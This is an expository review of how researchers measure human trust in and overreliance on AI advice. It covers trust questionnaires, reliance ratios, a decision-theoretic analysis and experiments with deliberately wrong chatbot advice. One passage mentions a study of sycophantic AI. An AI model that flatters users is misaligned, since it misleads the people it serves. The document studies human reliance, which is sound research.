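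In the combined data from all the experiments, with 1,372 people, higher trust went with a larger gap between people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. Worse reasoning among people with high trust is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it would lower accuracy whatever the chatbot answered. Trust was also only weakly related to scores on a short intelligence test. Those scores predicted resistance to wrong answers about as strongly as trust predicted acceptance of them.

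The effect of trust is also more consistent with the low correlations than the odds ratios suggest. In the second experiment, with 485 people, those who opened the chatbot at least twice averaged 4.44 on the trust scale, while the rest averaged 3.45. The published test of this difference has 2,269 degrees of freedom, far more than the number of participants, so each person was evidently counted several times, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference still holds after a rough correction, and it amounts to a little over half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between trust and frequent use. Trust was a highly significant predictor, and stronger than most others in the study, but it left most of the differences between people unexplained.

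Shaw and Nave's participants rated their trust after they had finished the task, so the ratings could reflect an attitude they brought with them, one that grew out of their behaviour, or a mixture. In the first two experiments, nobody had told them which answers were right before they gave their ratings. Someone who has just taken five answers from a chatbot may infer that they trust it. Patton mentions an early suggestion by Sheridan that depending on automation increases trust, because people want to trust what they depend on.

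Their third experiment shows how much behaviour can change with the situation. One group was paid for correct answers and told after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers in 42% of cases, compared with 20% in a group that received neither payment nor feedback. Because the experiment did not test payment and feedback separately, it cannot show which of them made the difference.

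### Preferring a human adviser and using the AI's advice

Attitudes predicted reliance less well in two investment experiments reported in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023). Participants (138 in one experiment and 578 in the other) stated whether they would prefer an AI or a human adviser, then played an investment game for money. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, received advice and made a final choice.

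In the first experiment, people slightly preferred human advisers on average, scoring 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human). Yet they gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice, with an average weight of 0.43 per round. Only people with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. The second experiment replicated these results.

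This is weaker evidence against trust scores than it may appear, because a preference between two advisers doesn't measure trust in either one. Someone who would rather have a human adviser may still think the AI gives good advice. During the game, people had to decide whether the advice they received was better than their own guess, and their preference between advisers had little bearing on that decision. The average preference was also so close to the middle that it left little room for a difference in behaviour.

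People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. This fits Lee and See's account, in which attitudes affect behaviour through intentions. It also fits a simpler rule that a question predicts behaviour better when it matches that behaviour more closely. "Do you intend to follow this adviser's recommendations?" is closer to the decision than "Do you prefer humans?", and a general score for trust in AI lies somewhere between them.

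### When trust scores should predict more

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in what participants knew about the system. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, participants had no feedback and no information about how often the chatbot was right. They had little else to go on besides their general attitude to AI, so differences in that attitude were likely to affect their decisions.

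By contrast, *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) found "notably low" correlations between trust and dependence when people were told how reliable an AI was. The 149 participants classified patterns in Kandinsky Figures, images made of simple geometric shapes, with recommendations from an AI. The rate at which they agreed with the AI matched the reliability stated in the instructions. When everyone has the same reliability figure and acts on it, differences in trust explain little of the variation in reliance.

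Experience with a particular system should also weaken the influence of a person's general tendency to trust, as *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes. A score for trust in AI in general may therefore predict what people do on their first day with a new tool but be a poor predictor of what they do after six months. A score for trust in that tool, taken after people have seen it succeed and fail, is more likely to predict later behaviour. Researchers who want to predict reliance should also measure people's confidence in doing the task themselves, because people compare that confidence with their trust in the tool.

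### What a low correlation allows one to predict

A correlation of 0.25, as in the rough estimate from Shaw and Nave's data, means that trust accounts for 0.25² = 6% of the variation in reliance. Knowing someone's trust score reduces the typical error in predicting their reliance by only

1 − √(1 − 0.25²) = 3%.

It may be easier to picture two people chosen at random. If both measures follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, the probability that the person with the higher trust score also relies more on the system is

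1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Probability that the more trusting person relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.37 | 14% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 80% |

Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the trust score of their health-advice scale and switching to the AI's advice. A manager who used a score with that correlation to pick the more reliant of two employees would be wrong almost four times in ten, which is too often for the score to be used to decide who needs extra training or supervision. A record of how each employee responded to the last fifty recommendations would be much more useful.

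Trust scores predict the average reliance of a group better than the reliance of one person. If the correlation is 0.25, the 20% of people with the highest trust scores will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in reliance. This difference is small, but across thousands of users it could help a company decide where to direct warnings about errors. A campaign to reduce trust might not reduce reliance by a corresponding amount, because a correlation across people does not show what happens when one person's trust changes.

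Some low correlations also understate the real relationship. If the trust score has a reliability of ρ₁ and the measure of behaviour a reliability of ρ₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Most trust scales have high reliability, but researchers sometimes observe only one or two decisions per person, and a single decision depends heavily on the case and on chance. If the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. Recording more decisions usually helps more than adding items to the questionnaire. Trust scores would still predict reliance imperfectly, because self-confidence, workload and the effort of checking also affect behaviour.

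### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

To predict behaviour, researchers need to ask about trust beforehand, but the questions could influence what people do next. Psychologists have found such question-behaviour effects in other areas. Rating whether an AI is deceptive might prompt people to look for deception, and those who have said they trust the AI might follow it to stay consistent.

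Schrills and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. They divided participants into four groups in a 2 × 2 design, varying whether people answered the trust questions before the first or second block of the task and whether the questionnaire was shorter or longer. This meant that only some participants had already thought about their trust when they began the first block. The researchers recorded how often people agreed with the AI and how long they took.

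Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire had a detectable effect on behaviour. This supports measuring trust before or during a task, but an experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.46 standard deviations. The instructions about the AI's reliability may also have influenced people so strongly that a few questions had little further effect. A questionnaire might have more influence on people who know nothing about a system and have to form an opinion in order to answer.

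On this evidence, asking about trust early seems less risky than asking only at the end, when people's answers may reflect what they have just done. Researchers who expect trust to change can ask before the task and again after an important event, such as the system's first error, then compare each person's change in trust with their change in behaviour. If they worry that the early questions affect behaviour, they can question a random part of the sample only at the end and check whether those people behave differently.

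## What has to be measured to detect overtrust

Scores on the MTQ's four-point performance subscale cannot be compared directly with an AI's accuracy, because respondents rate their agreement with statements and do not estimate how often the AI is right. Suppose a hospital's radiologists give an AI an average of 3.2 on this subscale, and tests show that the AI is right in 80% of cases. Dividing 3.2 by 4 gives 80%, which would make their trust look well calibrated. But the scale starts at 1, so 3.2 is only 73% of the way from bottom to top, which would make the same radiologists look slightly distrustful.

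Detecting overtrust requires a measure of trust, a measure of the system's ability and a way to compare them, and a questionnaire provides only the measure of trust. No score can serve as a threshold for overtrust, because the same score may suit one system and be too high for another. Scores also depend on the wording of the items. If researchers replaced "The system is reliable" with "The system never makes mistakes", the average score would fall even though people's trust in the system had not changed.

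Researchers could build a table that matches trust ratings to an AI's accuracy. They might let people practise with an AI, tell them truthfully that it is right in 80% of cases, and find that they rate their trust in it at 3.0 on average. A group that gave the same AI 3.2 would then seem to trust it a little too much. But the table would hold only for those questionnaire items, for similar people and for tasks in which errors are about equally serious. People may be happy with 80% accuracy from a program that sorts holiday photos but not from one that reads medical scans.

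### Asking for an estimate in percent

A simpler remedy is to ask people how often they think the system is right. Peters and Scharlau (2025) suggest in *Interacting with fallible AI* that future experiments measure perceived accuracy. Such estimates already showed that participants in the X-ray task by Rieger and colleagues underrated their adviser. If people estimated that an 80% accurate AI was right 95% of the time, that would show just as clearly that they overrate it.

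Researchers should compare each person's estimate of the system's reliability with its actual reliability, not just the average estimate. If a system is 80% reliable, and half its users estimate 60% while the other half estimate 100%, the average is correct even though every user is wrong by 20 points.

Researchers also have to decide which accuracy figure to compare people's estimates of an AI's accuracy with. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*) used an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. A participant who estimated its accuracy at 70% would have overrated it on those reviews and underrated it in general. The fairest comparison is usually with an AI's accuracy on the cases people have seen.

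Even a perfect estimate of an AI's overall accuracy covers only part of the problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish a belief about how often an AI is right overall from a judgement about whether it is right in a particular case. A nurse may know that an AI errs in one case out of five and still have no idea which cases those are.

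### Comparing a good system with a bad one

Researchers can also have people rate their trust in two systems whose quality the researchers know. If the better system gets higher ratings, trust responds to quality, which Lee and See call resolution. But researchers can't tell from ratings of 3.6 for a 95% accurate AI and 3.1 for a 60% accurate one whether 3.1 is too high, because the gap would be the same if everyone raised both ratings by 0.3. If the ratings were equal, researchers could conclude that people had misjudged at least one system, since the same level of trust can't suit both, but they couldn't tell which.

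People may also rate two systems equally because they have no way to tell them apart. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. They instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record gave a model no advantage when participants had no feedback.

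These figures describe behaviour, but ratings probably have the same problem. When a task gives no feedback, comparing a good system with a bad one mainly tests whether users can recognise quality.

### What a questionnaire without performance items can show

The problem gets worse when researchers drop the performance subscale, as in the study of AI design tools, and keep only purpose, transparency and utility. Performance ratings and accuracy at least both describe how well a system works, although in different units. A tool can get a high purpose rating whatever its accuracy, since well-meaning developers can build a poor tool. It can also get a high transparency rating from people who understand how it works and know that it is often wrong.

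The utility subscale comes closest to measuring how accurate people think a system is, because a system that is always wrong is rarely useful. But a tool that is right only 60% of the time may deserve a high utility score if its errors are easy to spot and it saves an hour a day. A study with this reduced questionnaire therefore cannot establish whether people overtrusted a system.

A questionnaire can still show differences between randomly assigned groups. If people who get explanations rate a tool's transparency 0.4 points higher than people who don't, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the explanations raised perceived transparency. The lack of a common unit doesn't matter here because both groups used the same scale.

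A difference between groups can show that at least one of them misjudged the system. When two groups use an identical system and only its description differs, their average ratings should be equal if both judge it correctly. So unless the difference was due to chance, at least one of Roesler's groups misjudged the transparency of the robot called Paul or PR-5, though the ratings do not show which.

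Researchers can often tell how well a system is doing even when participants cannot. If they know the right answers, they can record what participants do with good and bad advice.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of ratios for this purpose. Participants answer each question before and after seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers leave out every case in which the first answer already matched it. From the remaining cases they calculate:

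- relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice;
- relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. One minus relative self-reliance is the rate of overreliance among people who had the right answer before the AI gave them wrong advice.

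The following example has ten cases of each kind and two users with the same trust score.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1 to 4) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Switches to correct advice | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Resists wrong advice | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct final answers | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

A gives up seven correct answers for wrong ones, while B gives up only two. No analysis of their trust scores could reveal this.

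B does better overall here, but that depends on how often the advice is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of its disagreements with the user, A is correct in 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) of them and B in 0.7*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 5/7, or about 71%. If the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, A gets 84% of them right and B only 71%. A still accepts seven out of ten wrong recommendations, but these are now so rare that B makes more errors by rejecting good advice than A does by accepting bad advice.

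The hotel-review experiment also found nearly equal trust scores in two groups. One group of about 100 people saw only the AI's verdict on each review, while another also saw which words had influenced it. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in the first group and 4.40 in the second. But people who saw the highlighted words switched to correct advice in 39% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% in the other group. The two groups resisted wrong advice about equally often (69% and 72%). The difference in switching only just reached significance (p = 0.05), so it needs replication.

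Explanations that help people accept correct advice can also make them worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people given explanations that only highlighted features, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation. Someone who measured only switching to correct advice would have recommended the examples without noticing this harm.

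Combining the ratios into one number has similar drawbacks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so a score of 1 means people follow advice regardless of whether it is right. A scores 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and B scores 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. But someone who followed 10% of correct advice and 2% of wrong advice would score 5, despite rejecting 90% of the correct advice.

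The percentage of appropriate decisions can also be misleading, because it rises whenever people follow more advice and most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this percentage by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

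Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures of it. Ten checked whether people's final answers followed correct advice and departed from wrong advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured whether the AI's influence had improved or worsened people's decisions.

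If a person and an AI make the same mistake independently, the simple check counts it as overreliance, while the ratios exclude it. The ratios are therefore better evidence that the AI caused the error, but they use fewer cases. If a radiologist is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only the AI will be right on about 18 of 100 scans, and only the radiologist on about 8. Estimating both ratios for one person would take hundreds of scans, which is why Schemmer and colleagues selected so many reviews that the AI got wrong.

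### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

A user who ends up with wrong answers may follow the AI too often, or may follow it about as often as they should but choose the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues separate these problems with a method from decision theory. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare three scores:

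- the score of an ideal user, who makes the best possible use of the available information in every case;
- the best score an ideal user could get with the same reliance level as the real person;
- the real person's score.

The gap between the first two is the loss from misplaced reliance, and the gap between the last two is the loss from poor discrimination, or failure to tell good advice from bad.

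In the example above, an ideal user would follow the ten correct recommendations, reject the ten wrong ones and get all 20 cases right. User A follows the AI 16 times, so A can get at most 14 cases right, by following all ten correct recommendations and six wrong ones. User B follows it nine times and can get at most 19 right, by following nine correct recommendations and rejecting the rest.

| | User A | User B |
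|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Best score at that reliance level | 14 | 19 |
| Actual score | 12 | 15 |
| Lost through misplaced reliance | 6 | 1 |
| Lost through poor discrimination | 2 | 4 |

A would benefit from following the AI less. B already follows it slightly less than an ideal user would, so a general warning about errors would probably do harm. B needs help recognising which advice is wrong. Someone who saw only their equal trust scores would have had no reason to treat them differently.

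A's smaller loss from poor discrimination does not mean that A is better at spotting errors, because someone who follows the AI 16 times out of 20 has little room to be selective. Choosing those 16 cases at random would give ten correct answers on average. A gets two of the four additional correct answers possible at that rate of following, and B gets five of the nine possible at B's rate.

The calculation also assumes that an ideal user could recognise every error, which is often unrealistic. If wrong advice looks exactly like correct advice, even an ideal user can do no better than always following the AI or always ignoring it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds for the ideal score.

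When people can't detect an AI's errors and the AI is more accurate than they are, their best policy is to follow it every time, so even someone with well-calibrated trust will accept all of its wrong answers. Rarely rejecting wrong advice is therefore not enough to prove overtrust. Researchers also need to know what people believed about the AI's accuracy and whether they could have noticed the errors.

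This distinction changed how one experiment was interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but that this worsened their results very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's trust would have hardly improved results.

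### When the advice is wrong by design

Researchers can avoid much of this complexity by making sure the advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI that was almost always wrong about these details.

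In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it.

This design can show overreliance without a trust questionnaire or even a first answer from each person. The researchers know that the advice is wrong, so following it cannot be appropriate. Because they assigned people to the groups at random, the group without the AI shows how the others would have done on their own. On average, access to the AI reduced the number of correct answers by about 18 per 100 questions. Shaw and Nave's experiments with a secretly manipulated chatbot used much the same logic, but did not record whether people would rather have said "I don't know".

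When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, people lose nothing by taking the AI's suggestion instead of saying "I don't know", so the fall in declined answers is not necessarily a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment with these payments, people without the AI declined 21% of questions and got 33% right, while people with the AI declined 2% and got 17% right. These averages imply a loss of about 1 cent per question without the AI and about 6 cents with it. The payments did make people consult the AI less often, from 5.4 to 4.9 times out of six.

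The same experiment comes close to a direct test of calibration, because participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the AI or payments, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the answers right. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right. Confidence ratings are not exactly probabilities, but that probably doesn't explain why confidence closely matched accuracy in the first group and far exceeded it in the second.

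However, people rated confidence in their own answers, not trust in the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people took the advice because they trusted the AI, because seeing an answer made it feel less risky to commit to one, or because fluent wording kept them from noticing their doubts. Participants may also have had good reasons to expect correct answers. They never saw the name of the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, and several leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. People used to better chatbots could have reasonably but wrongly guessed that this one would be right too.

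Nearly all the advice was wrong, so the experiments also cannot show whether people would have been more receptive to good advice. They measure something close to relative self-reliance but do not estimate relative AI reliance. Someone who follows everything an AI suggests could behave the same way in these experiments as someone who is usually good at spotting errors, but not in films.

### When the advice gets worse midway

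Trust ratings that closely followed a system's quality would at least reveal changes in it. Peters and Scharlau tested whether ratings do follow quality with 131 people at Paderborn University in Germany, some in a laboratory and some online. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and with advice from a supposed AI in another.

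The second session had nine blocks of 24 images. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks. The chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and returned to 90% for the last three. After every second block and at the end, participants answered one question about how much they trusted the advice and one about how much they distrusted it.

According to the results section and the conclusion, neither trust nor distrust changed noticeably when accuracy first dropped to 75%, but trust had fallen and distrust had risen after the blocks at 60% and 45%. When the advice improved again, people's performance recovered, but their trust and distrust did not. If that is correct, people gave about the same ratings to advice that was right roughly half the time and to advice that was right 90% of the time.

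The paper's abstract states that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs in the published regression tables indicate the same if the listed weights are applied literally. The abstract is probably wrong, because a rise in trust would be strange after so many errors, and the results and discussion consistently describe a fall. The data are publicly available, so other researchers can check.

Participants may also have been more reasonable than the lack of recovery suggests, because the questions did not specify a period and they could have rated the advice over the whole session. The table shows the planned accuracy up to each rating.

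| Rating | Accuracy in the latest block | Average accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| After block 2 | 90% | 90% |
| After block 4 | 75% | 86% |
| After block 6 | 45% | 75% |
| After block 8 | 90% | 79% |
| After block 9 | 90% | 80% |

Someone who based each rating on the average so far would have barely changed their rating after block 4, lowered it after block 6 and hardly raised it again, the pattern Peters and Scharlau describe. To find out whether people notice a recovery, researchers should ask about "the last 24 recommendations" rather than the AI's advice in general.

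The ratings leave out how people responded to right and wrong advice, which their behaviour in the experiment shows. When the advice contradicted a participant's answer from the first session, people switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong, so they could clearly tell good advice from bad to some extent. Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the advice, since people gave their first answers at least a day earlier and might have changed their minds anyway.

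People with higher average trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Trust seems to have made people more receptive to both, so a high score could go with a benefit or a loss depending on whether the advice was correct.

Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice. The instruction hardly protected them from wrong advice, and they benefited slightly less from correct advice. This is a reason to doubt that making people generally more suspicious will fix overreliance.

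### Tasks with no known right answer

Researchers can calculate the ratios only if they know which advice was right. Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody has it yet, as when a radiologist decides whether a nodule is malignant. Other tasks may have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points this out about personal and moral advice, and Raees and Papangelis note that it is often true of text and images from generative AI. They describe suitable measures of reliance for such systems as highly underexplored, and trust ratings cannot substitute for those measures.

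When a task has no single correct answer, planted errors are often the best substitute for one. A holiday may have no single best itinerary, but an itinerary that puts the traveller in Rome and Oslo on the same afternoon is wrong. Researchers can insert such errors into an AI's output and count how many people accept them. The result applies only to errors of that kind, since people who notice an impossible itinerary may still miss an overpriced hotel. In a hospital, someone also has to intercept planted errors before they affect a patient.

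Researchers need to plant enough errors to measure detection without making the system seem much less reliable than it is. If half the output is wrong, participants may learn to distrust a system they would otherwise have good reason to trust, and the results will not apply to normal use. If errors are rare, estimates of each person's detection rate are imprecise. When a person catches two planted errors out of five, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Researchers can estimate a group's average much more precisely by planting a few errors for each of many people.

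A panel of experts can judge advice when nobody knows the right answer, ideally without knowing whether it came from an AI. In the study of sycophantic AI, the forum's verdicts on people's conflicts served a similar purpose. Panels can separate acceptable advice from clearly bad advice, but experts can share mistaken assumptions.

Even random mistakes by the panel shrink the measured difference between how often people follow correct and wrong advice. If a task has two possible answers, correct and wrong advice are equally common, and the panel picks the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. User B follows 70% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. If the panel is wrong in 20% of cases, B will appear to follow 60% and 30%, so B will seem worse at telling them apart, with a difference of 30 percentage points instead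 of 50. Researchers should at least report how often the experts disagreed and repeat the analysis using only the cases on which they were unanimous.

Later outcomes may supply the right answer. One experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed used rearrest records to judge predictions about defendants. A biopsy can do the same for a nodule. But outcomes can be misleading when they depend on the decision. If a radiologist accepts an AI's "benign" label, the patient may never have a biopsy, and a missed cancer may come to light only years later, if at all. The cases in which people wrongly relied on the AI are then the least likely to appear in the data. Doing biopsies on a random sample of nodules would avoid this, but would be hard to justify for patients who probably don't need one. Follow-up scans are a more realistic check.

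Reports of accidents and other harm are another source of evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a language model criteria for identifying incidents that involve overreliance, such as people following a recommendation without evaluating it critically. The criteria exclude cases in which an AI made an error but no human had relied on it too much. Such reports can reveal kinds of overreliance that nobody thought to test, but not how common overreliance is, because people rarely report following wrong advice without consequences, or checking it and finding the error.

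When no answer to a dilemma is better than another, researchers can still measure how strongly an AI influences people by randomly assigning them opposite recommendations. If 70% choose to confess a secret when the AI recommends confessing, and 30% do when it recommends silence, the advice has shifted choices by 40 percentage points. But without a standard for good advice, researchers should describe this shift as influence, not overreliance.
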